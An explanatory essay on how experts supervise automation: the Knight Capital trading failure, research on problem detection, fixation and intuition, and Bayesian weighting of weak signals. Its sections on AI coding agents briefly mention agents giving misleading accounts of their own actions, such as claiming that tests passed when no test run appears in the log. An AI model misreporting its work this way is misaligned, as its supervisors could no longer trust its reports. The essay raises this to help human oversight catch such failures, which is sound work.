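# How experts supervise automation: noticing anomalies, reading weak signals, anticipating consequences and deciding when to stop

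## What the supervisor of an automated system has to notice and decide

Machines now do much of the work that people once did by hand, from flying an airliner to routing share orders, while a person watches. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and the person who watches the system and can intervene is the supervisor, or operator. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, describes the role in nearly the same way for automated decisions about people. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. The EU's AI Act includes a duty of such oversight. The EDPS also warns against the common assumption that operators will inevitably catch whatever goes wrong. A trading failure from 2012 shows how they can miss problems.

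### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The facts below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their direct connection to the exchanges.

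Knight's automated router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. Knight wrote new code for the router to handle a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

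The old function, Power Peg, had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore held a program that, once activated, would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in.

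When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders without pause. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that mixed positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled order, so they could not quickly tell where the large positions came from. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, produced no automated alerts and ran late when volumes were high. The technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and further incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too.

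In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff faced four different tasks that morning and did better at the first than at the others. They noticed an anomaly when senior people saw the positions accumulating at the open. They gave no weight to the e-mails, which were a weak signal. They did not foresee what their own intervention would do. They also did not stop the router, and Knight had no procedure for doing so. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm was already familiar with the idea,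 since it had automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one of its trading groups.

Hindsight affects our judgment of the e-mails more than of anything else in the story. The SEC believes that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event. That may be right, but the SEC doesn't report how many similar messages arrived on ordinary mornings, so it is hard to say how alarming 97 of them should have been. The wording cannot have helped either, since anyone who believed that Power Peg was long out of use may have read "Power Peg disabled" as a plain statement of fact.

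Missing controls also contributed to the failure, and much of the SEC's criticism concerns them. For example, the firm had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders. The system averaged about 1,500 executions a second, so a more alert supervisor could have reduced the loss but could hardly have avoided one after 9:30.

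### Frames, cues and the terms for being right or wrong

"Cognitive framing" here means holding an interpretation of what a system is doing, testing it against new information, and replacing it when it no longer fits. It is not an established technical term. The nearest established idea is a theory of sensemaking (how people work out what is going on) by the psychologist Gary Klein with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. Klein's web page *Data-Frame Theory* describes frames as explanatory structures that account for the data and guide the search for more. Data suggest a frame, and the frame then determines what a person will count as data. Someone at Knight who assumed that all eight servers ran the new code had no reason to look for old code on one of them.

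| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The interpretation a person currently holds of what is going on | "The new code is running on every server." |
| Cue | A piece of information that a person treats as meaningful for judging the situation | A nurse sees that a baby's heel is still bleeding minutes after a blood test, and takes it as a sign of illness. |
| Anomaly | An observation, or the absence of one, that does not fit the current frame | A warship receives a report of a missile launch, yet no other ship nearby mentions a missile. |
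| Weak signal | A sign of trouble too faint or ambiguous to establish on its own that something is wrong | An automated e-mail, of a kind that staff seldom read, reports an error in the router. |
| Second-order effect | A consequence of an action's direct result, often later or elsewhere in the system | Technicians remove new code, and the old code underneath starts to trade. |
| Hit | The supervisor suspects a fault, and there is one | A nurse calls the doctor to a baby who does have an infection. |
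| Miss | There is a fault, and the supervisor does not suspect it | Another nurse takes the same baby to be sleepy. |
| False alarm | The supervisor suspects a fault, and there is none | A crew prepares its defences against a missile that nobody fired. |

The last three terms come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise. A fourth outcome is the correct rejection, in which a supervisor rightly leaves a healthy system alone. Correct rejections fill most of the working day, and nobody remarks on them. Any judgement of skill has to include all four outcomes, because a supervisor who suspected a fault every time would never miss one but would be useless.

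### Detecting a problem and diagnosing it

The nurses in the table come from a real incident, one of many that *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) draws from interviews with nurses, firefighters, naval officers, surgeons and others. The paper defines detection as the point at which people first become concerned that events may be taking an unexpected and undesirable course that could require action. Detection is separate from diagnosis, which is working out what the problem is, though the two often happen together.

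An experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a new colleague who had nearly finished her orientation. Walking past an incubator, she noticed at a glance that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. She then looked at the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and saw that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. When she asked how the baby was doing, her colleague said it seemed kind of sleepy. The experienced nurse went straight to the doctor and told him they were in big trouble with this baby. He started antibiotics and ordered cultures, which are laboratory tests for infection. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

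The new nurse had also seen the temperature fall over four readings, and had turned up the heat in the incubator each time. She took this to mean that the baby was getting cold, while her instructor thought it was getting sick. The instructor's concern, based on a handful of cues, was enough to begin treatment before test results could confirm anything.

Klein and colleagues treat these accounts from memory as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate records, and they did not count how often each pattern occurred. The distinction does not depend on such counts. People who supervise a system see a fault only through its symptoms, and only if some sensor registers them. At Knight the fault was old code on one server, the symptom was an account filling with unexplained positions, and the sensor was a slow screen that showed no limits. Knight's staff could detect a problem this way, but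 diagnosing it was much harder, and they spent the expensive minutes on diagnosis with the router still running.

A supervisor can disconnect a router without knowing what is wrong with it, but repairing it requires a diagnosis. The team presumably suspected the new code, which was in its first day of use, so removing it was a sensible step. But the diagnosis was wrong, and removing the code multiplied the fault.

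### What automation leaves to the person

Mornings like Knight's are hard in large part because they are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made that argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before most trading was automatic. The paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. According to Bainbridge, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, possibly "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks are broadly to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, to take over or call someone who can.

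Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a novice again, and later researchers have measured such losses of skill. Operators take over when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than average.

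Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. To intervene, they also need to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must intervene suddenly has no such time to prepare. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

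Bainbridge cites earlier vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

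Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an "impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement would be good enough to approve decisions it was not good enough to make.

Her remedies depend on how fast a process fails and how easily and cheaply it can be stopped. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. Where the process can wait several minutes while an operator thinks, manual shutdown will do. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise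 it. Knight's router probably should have stopped automatically, but Knight relied on people to stop it.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and some of those studies conflict with its argument. In one that Bainbridge cites, pilots facing an emergency with the aircraft itself reported more planning when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think. So automation can help supervisors as well as dull them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

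The supervisor of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little or no human input, is in a similar position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, applies Bainbridge's irony to agents. A simple program could have checked the router at Knight, because orders out should match orders in. Agents are harder to check because they work out for themselves how to do the task, and a long text or a piece of code often has no single right answer to compare it with. The paper adds that agents produce steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, that nobody can list their possible failures in advance, and that an agent's account of its own actions may be misleading. More of the supervisor's work also moves to the end of the task. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 experienced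 developers working with their coding agents, divides supervision into seven stages, where the classic scheme for autopilots and industrial robots has five. Reviewing the output and fixing it by hand became separate stages. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents said they were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about the erosion of their own understanding of the code. The survey did not measure how often these problems occur. Such bugs are silent defects, errors that trigger no alarm and pass the available checks, so the supervisor doesn't get even the kind of warning that the 97 e-mails gave at Knight.

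## How experts notice that something does not look right

A silent defect triggers no alarm, so the supervisor has to notice when something is wrong with the output or the system's behaviour. Nurses, firefighters and naval officers were doing this long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Psychologists have studied how they do it, mostly by interviewing them about difficult incidents and sometimes through experiments.

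### Recognising a situation

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average, and each described a non-routine incident, usually from the previous year. The researchers went back through the incidents with them and asked about 156 points at which they could have acted differently. They found any sign that a commander had compared two or more options at less than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a typical one and taken the action that usually goes with it.

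The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. Klein (1997) describes three versions of it in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a survey for the US Army. In the simplest version, which is probably also the most common, a person recognizes a situation as familiar. That recognition gives them a sense of which cues matter, what will happen next, which goals are reasonable and what to do, and they act on it.

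When a situation is unclear from the start, or becomes unclear because something unexpected happens, a person may fit the known facts together into a story. If the facts allow more than one reading, the person may try a story for each and judge which is the most coherent and believable.

In the remaining version, the person understands the situation but wants to check the action before taking it. They imagine carrying it out there and look for weaknesses. If they find one, they try to repair the plan, and if they can't, they consider the next most typical action. Fire commanders want the first option that works, since the fire may grow exponentially while they look for the best one.

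The expectations matter most to a supervisor. A commander who takes a blaze for an ordinary kitchen fire expects water to knock it down. If the flames come straight back, they stand out because of that expectation, and the commander learns that it may be a different kind of fire before knowing which kind.

The fireground study relies on the commanders' memory and introspection. Its interviewers first pressed them to describe rational deliberation and asked for other kinds of description only when they got none, so the commanders probably were not just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. However, the interviewers had to infer many of the alternatives, because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options.

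Later studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others gave similar results. Klein reports that the model accounts for 50% to 95% of the decisions experienced people made in these studies. The percentages describe how people decided, not how often they were right. Klein explains that this research concentrates on tasks that have no right answer and treats the experts' own strategies as the standard.

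### When an expectation fails

The data/frame theory covers what happens when a situation stops looking familiar. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, argue that people trying to make sense of events always begin with some viewpoint, or frame, however minimal. The frame leads them to expect certain things, and they add detail to it as long as what they find fits.

When an expectation fails, experts can keep their frame (their current interpretation of the situation) by explaining the anomaly away. They can also question the frame, compare it with a rival, or replace it. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues place detection at the point of questioning, when a person first suspects that the frame is incomplete or wrong.

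In one of their cases, from the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US Navy cruiser received a false report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in his general direction. He quickly prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. If there had been one, they should all have detected it and alerted one another. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, so he turned most of his attention to other matters but kept the ship in its defensive posture.

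The evidence in this case was silence on the radio, which was meaningful only to someone who knew what he should be hearing. The commander came to doubt a frame that was alarming, so the skill that raises suspicion can also help to clear a false alarm. A supervisor of an AI agent can likewise treat an absence as an anomaly, for example when the agent reports that all the tests passed but its log contains no test run.

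### Do discrepancies add up?

Klein and colleagues argued against a 1986 proposal by the management researcher D. A. Cowan that people detect a problem when discrepancies between what they observe and what they want accumulate past a threshold. Cowan had not based this on an analysis of real incidents, so Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incident accounts from their earlier projects and added eight new interviews. Five were with commanders of wildland fire crews who had recently had to retreat to safety. Three were with surgeons who watched videotapes of gallbladder removals and discussed when they would switch from keyhole to open surgery.

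Their main objection is that people have to recognize a discrepancy before they can add it to a total. Recognizing it is often the difficult part, and depends more on what a person expects than on what they want. The two nurses in the neonatal unit saw the same baby, and the instructor was worried at first glance. Each of the four falling temperatures differed from what the trainee wanted, but after the last one she was apparently no closer to suspecting an infection.

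Klein and colleagues think the trainee could probably tell mottled skin from normal skin. But she lacked the other frame, a baby with sepsis, which connected the skin, the rounded belly, the temperature and the bleeding heel. On this view, spotting the cue and reinterpreting the situation may be a single mental act, which explains why many of the signs were clear only to the person who was already worried.

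Cowan's view has some support here. The instructor also gathered several signs before she went to the doctor, and Klein and colleagues accept that these made her more concerned than one sign would have. They argue that the pattern the signs formed mattered more than their number. But an accumulation model could account for this by weighting each sign according to experience and the other signs present. The interviews can't rule out such a model, in which an expert's first glance might carry enough weight to pass the threshold by itself.

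Klein and colleagues do not reject accumulation altogether. They describe three ways in which a person may come to doubt a frame:

- Something flatly contradicts it. In a naval exercise, a cruiser expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft detected six and took them for the lead flight. The crew dealt with them, and then more than 30 aircraft approached from another direction. Nobody needed expertise to see that the first six had been a feint, though by then it was too late to intercept the main raid at a safe range.
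- Small discrepancies build up until the frame gives way. Klein and colleagues doubt that this happens smoothly. Someone who has let the early ones pass has probably explained them away, and may become more committed to the frame each time, until they suddenly abandon it.
- A person grasps the meaning of a subtle cue, as the instructor did with the baby's skin. Klein and colleagues chose mostly incidents of this kind, because they are the hardest to detect.

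They also predict that decisive evidence will have less effect on a person who has already explained away a series of minor anomalies, which researchers could test. If they are right, a supervisor who has found innocent explanations for ten small oddities in an agent's work will be less able to react to a large one than someone who has just started supervising.

The choice of incidents limits what anyone can conclude from them. Klein and colleagues say that none of their cases fitted Cowan's model, but they had looked for subtle cases and kept no counts. Their new interviews yielded fewer than ten incidents. They suggest testing their account by varying expertise and alertness and measuring the effect on detection.

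### What makes a cue subtle

Some of the cues in these incidents were faint, but many were easy to see and hard to interpret. In cases that doctors describe as "going sour", a patient gets worse slowly, and nobody notices because each symptom looks harmless on its own. The rate of change was often more informative than the level. When there are two faults, people may attribute all the symptoms to the one they find first and miss the other, which may be worse.

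A cue can also be something that would be normal in a different situation. A nurse caring for a very premature baby noticed fine tremors on one side of its body and told the charge nurse that she thought it was having seizures. The doctors disagreed. By the next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. The baby was also thrusting its tongue slightly, which looked like a sucking reflex, but babies born at 25 weeks don't normally have one. On the third night the nurse persuaded a physician to order tests, which showed a severe bleed. The doctors treated the seizures, and the baby eventually went home unharmed.

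Experts also need to know how far to trust their instruments. Another nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky, which looked to her like low blood sugar. A test strip showed a level between 45 and 90, above the critical limit of 45. She repeated the test several times and kept thinking of reasons why it might be wrong, such as faulty strips, too little time, or hot water instead of cold. Finally she asked someone from the laboratory to draw blood, which showed a level of 25.

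This nurse explained away objective evidence to protect her frame, and she was right. A person doing this may struggle to tell it apart from the mistake of holding on to a wrong idea. But she also asked for a better test, one that could have shown she was wrong, and a supervisor can copy that habit without having her experience.

Attitude seems to matter as well. In half of the neonatal incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed, the nurses were already vigilant, which helped them see what early cues meant. Skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that needs close watching, while less skilled ones more often try only to make the best estimate. It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence. People may well remember being suspicious when they turned out to be right, and they have less reason to remember suspicions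 that came to nothing. Interviews about memorable incidents therefore provide little information about false alarms, which laboratory experiments can count.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists are good subjects for such experiments because researchers can establish which patients had cancer. Evans, Haygood and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked them to judge whether each image was abnormal and to show where the abnormality was (*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases even when viewing the mammogram of the opposite breast*, 2016).

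They could tell abnormal from normal images better than chance, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the average impressions that abnormal and normal images make, divided by how much those impressions vary (their standard deviation). A d′ of zero means guessing. At a d′ of 1, an observer who favours neither answer would catch about 69% of the abnormal images and wrongly flag about 31% of the normal ones.

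However, the radiologists did no better than chance when they had to point to the abnormality. They could still tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance when the image showed only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one, so the signal can't just be a glimpse of the tumour. Evans and colleagues also found that the signal did not depend on differences between the two breasts and did not seem to be a simple judgement of tissue density. They suggest that experts learn to pick up some statistical property spread across the whole image.

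This is probably the closest an experiment has come to the nurse's first glance at the incubator. It shows that an expert can have real information that something is wrong without knowing what or where it is. Such a judgement is a useful reason to look again, but it flags nearly a third of healthy images, which is too many to justify starting treatment on that basis alone.

Experts can look directly at something unusual and still not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not see it, although an eye tracker showed that most of them had looked directly at its location.

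Expertise offered little protection against this blindness but did not cause it, since none of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either. Gorillas do not occur in lungs, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often radiologists miss real diseases that they are not looking for. It does show that a trained person can look straight at something large and strange without noticing it when the task is to find something else. Similarly, a programmer who reads an agent's code for logic errors could look directly at a deleted security check and miss it.

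The two experiments are compatible. In one, the radiologists had to judge whether an image was abnormal, which they had practised for years. In the other, they were looking for a specified target, and their training had not prepared them for a gorilla. So we should expect an expert supervisor to be good at sensing familiar kinds of trouble and much worse at noticing new ones.

### Fixation

Missing a cue is often harmless if people pick up the next one. It is more dangerous to keep missing or dismissing cues. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, a chapter on error in medicine and similar fields, Cook and Woods (1994) call this fixation, which occurs when people keep to an inappropriate judgement or course of action despite opportunities to revise it. Their first assessment is usually reasonable given what they knew at the time, but they don't change it when the situation changes or more evidence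 arrives.

Fixation takes several forms. Some people jump from one explanation to the next and never consider the right one. Others stick to a single idea and may keep repeating the same action or checking the same readings, even though they can see that it isn't working. Still others carry on as if everything were normal and find reasons to discount each sign that it isn't. According to Cook and Woods, the teams involved in the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents similarly failed to revise their assessments.

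An incident during heart surgery shows how a frame can hide the cause of a problem from competent people. Cook and Woods use it to discuss attention more generally, and do not call it a fixation. The patient's blood pressure was high, so a physician started an automatic pump-like controller to deliver a drug that would lower it. The device sounded an alarm. Someone found a closed valve in the tubing, opened it and restarted the device, but the same alarm sounded again. The alarm apparently meant that no drug was flowing.

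In fact the drug was pouring in. The device detected drops, but the stream was too fast for separate drops to form. The blood pressure was falling by this time, so the operator pressed the button marked "off". This cut the power to the device but left the tube open.

As the pressure kept falling, the team searched for the cause. They saw that the device was off and ruled it out. A metal shield hid the shrinking bag of fluid, and the tubes were hard to trace because several such devices were in use. Meanwhile, the team treated the low pressure with the right kind of drug. They turned their attention to the bags already on the stand only when they were hanging a new one, and later found that the bag with the first drug was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

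The team's frame was "off means that nothing is flowing", which was true of every device they had reason to think about. They succeeded by treating the danger while the cause was still unknown. Cook and Woods regard this shift from diagnosis to managing the disturbance as crucial, because it keeps the system stable until someone can find the fault. Knight's technology team, by contrast, went on diagnosing with the router connected.

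Expertise may make fixation more likely. Klein and colleagues suggest that experts are better equipped to explain away inconvenient data, because someone who knows a system well knows many harmless reasons for an odd reading. They cite work on paediatric cardiologists who misread a misleading case and used their medical knowledge to dismiss the signs of their mistake. The suggestion is plausible, but Klein and colleagues support it with examples and don't compare how often experts and novices become fixated.

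It is also unfair to treat every dismissed sign as an error. Many systems produce frequent nuisance alarms, and an operator who took each one seriously would never form a coherent picture. In some problems, the early cues point strongly to a wrong answer and the later, weaker ones point to the right answer, so a method that usually works can fail. Cook and Woods warn that it is dangerously easy to decide afterwards which cue "should" have alerted the people involved.

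Fixated people discount the evidence they have, so more evidence of the same kind may not free them. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, report that breaking a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh point of view. Organisations have tried to provide this by adding someone with a different background or having some team members form their opinions separately. A developer who has spent an afternoon alone with a coding agent usually has nobody nearby who can offer a fresh view.

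### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The research so far gives reasons both to admire experts' intuition and to distrust it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposing views, tried to settle when to trust it. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein for studying experts whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

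People can develop real intuition only when the environment is regular enough, with stable relationships between the cues they can observe and what happens next. They also need the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein considered firefighting and medicine fairly regular in this sense. They thought that long-term politics and individual share prices were effectively unpredictable from the available cues, so nobody could develop real intuition about them. An environment can be regular and still involve chance. In poker, for example, good players still lose hands, but the odds are stable and can be learned.

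Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of their intuition whether or not the conditions hold. The conditions also apply to each task separately, so an expert in one part of a job may have no special skill in another.

Neither condition holds fully for the output of AI systems. Programming languages are very regular, so an experienced programmer has a sound basis for judging whether code will work. Signs that the author was out of their depth are less reliable. Clumsy naming or a hesitant explanation may reveal a human beginner, but a language model can write wrong code as neatly as right code and explain both just as confidently. Developers also replace their models often, and the next model may make different mistakes from the ones a supervisor has learned to spot.

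Supervisors get feedback within seconds when code does not run, but they may not learn of a silent defect for months, if ever, and in the meantime they remember approving the code as a good decision. People who work with agents will therefore probably develop better intuition for obvious failures than for silent ones. This inference from the two conditions is no substitute for measurement, but it is a reason to be cautious when developers say they have a feel for when the agent is wrong.

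### Does expertise carry over to AI agents?

People who know a subject well seem to get more out of an agent. The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

One of Anthropic's Claude models read the transcripts and rated how expert each user appeared to be at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. The rating applied to the task, not the person's job, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as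 an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules an account reconciliation script must enforce and catch the month-end special case that it gets wrong.

The model also judged whether each session had succeeded. A "verified" success required hard evidence as well, such as passing tests or saved code changes that matched the task. Anthropic then compared sessions that had the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and whose users came from the same broad occupational group.

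| Outcome | Rated novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

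"Trouble" here means evidence such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. "Abandoned" means the session failed and produced no code.

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. A working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes, and deep expertise adds a little more. This makes sense if novices have a difficulty like the trainee nurse's. Someone who doesn't know what a correct reconciliation looks like can't recognize an incorrect one, and can't suggest an alternative when the agent gets stuck.

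A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits how the work was divided, since users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Experts also had more to supervise. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this gap reflects differences in the tasks and the users. After adjusting for those, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output.

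A weakness of the comparison between novices and experts is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Users who ask the agent to run tests are also likely to be rated as more expert, and those tests produce the hard evidence required for a verified success. Partial success does not require such evidence and also shows a gap, but it too was judged by the model. Anthropic reports that its ratings agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, and acknowledges that they remain hard to validate.

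Anthropic could not see what happened to the code afterwards, including whether anyone used it. Its measure of success therefore can't be used to estimate how often experts notice errors that nothing else reveals. If an agent wrote code with a silent defect, the tests passed and the user saved the changes, the session could count as a verified success whether the user was a novice or an expert.

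## How faint and ambiguous signs become grounds for action

Most odd things a supervisor notices are harmless, so acting on each one wastes a lot of effort, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. How much a faint sign should count depends on how common faults are and how often the sign appears when nothing is wrong. Supervisors seldom know either figure, but researchers in hospitals have measured both for one such sign, the unease of a doctor or nurse.

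### Where the idea of weak signals comes from

The term "weak signal" comes from business strategy. Igor Ansoff, who helped found strategic management as a field, pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) that most of the firms surprised by the petroleum crisis of the 1970s had planning systems. His later paper *Strategic issue management* (1980) compares periodic planning with systems that respond to signals as they arrive. The book *Weak Signals for Strategic Intelligence* traces the term to Ansoff's metaphor of radar, which can detect what may suddenly appear ahead, unlike a forecast that extends past trends.

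Later writers on management complain that firms collect weak signals and then ignore them. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that most organisations dismiss weak signals as anomalies, mainly because they are bad at amplifying them. But firms are usually right to dismiss an anomaly, and the famous surprises alone are a poor guide to how often they are wrong.

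A supervisor has an advantage here over a corporate strategist. Oil crises are too rare for anyone to count how often a given sign comes before one, but someone who watches an automated system do the same kind of task hundreds of times could, in principle, keep such a count for its failures.

### Why the sign was ambiguous at the time

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

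For *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists in Norway re-examined earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. They classed 22% of the cancers as missed, meaning that the earlier images had obvious findings, and another 32% as showing minimal signs. But these radiologists knew that every woman had cancer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that estimates of the share of cancers missed in this way range from 10% to 35%, and depend on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis.

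Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied both of NASA's space shuttle accidents, found that their warning signs also seemed clear only in hindsight. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, for years before this destroyed Challenger in 1986. Foam had also been breaking off the fuel tank for years before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that neither problem stood out at the time because many parts had anomalies on every mission.

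Investigators also see a biased sample, because they start with a failure and work back to the signs that came before it. This can show how often a sign appears when there is a fault, but not how often it appears on days when nothing goes wrong. That second figure is missing for the warning e-mails at Knight Capital.

### How much a sign should change the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the two figures. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

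posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a fault before considering a sign, and they come from the base rate, which is how often faults are present. The posterior odds take the sign into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears when there is a fault than when there is none.

Suppose an automated system goes wrong in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a certain sign is 20 times as likely to appear in a run that goes wrong as in one that doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 20). The prior odds of failure are 1 to 999, so the odds after seeing the sign are 20 to 999. That is a probability of 20 in 1,019, or about 2%, so about 98% of the sign's appearances are false alarms.

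Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty and 99,900 are sound. If the sign appears in 60% of the faulty runs and 3% of the sound ones, the supervisor will see it in 60 faulty runs and 2,997 sound ones. Checking all 3,057 would find 60 faults, compared with about three in the same number of runs picked at random. The sign is therefore very useful, even though about 98% of the runs that show it are sound. The other 40 faulty runs never show it, so its absence only lowers the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 0.04%.

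A second sign can greatly raise the odds of a fault, but only if it is independent of the first. Two signs are independent if seeing one makes the other no more or less likely, both among faulty runs and among sound ones. If the second sign also has a ratio of 20, the odds rise to 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%.

Signs with a common cause add much less. For example, a run that takes unusually long tends to leave an unusually large log, whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose a large log appears in 80% of slow runs that are faulty and 40% of those that are sound. For a supervisor who already knows the run was slow, the large log has a likelihood ratio of only 2, however strong it might be as evidence on its own.

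| What the supervisor has seen | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One sign with a ratio of 20 | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| That sign and a related one that adds a ratio of 2 | 40 to 999 | 4% |
| That sign and an independent one with a ratio of 20 | 400 to 999 | 29% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sign adds a weight to a running total. This resembles Cowan's accumulation model, except that the weight here depends on which signs have already appeared.

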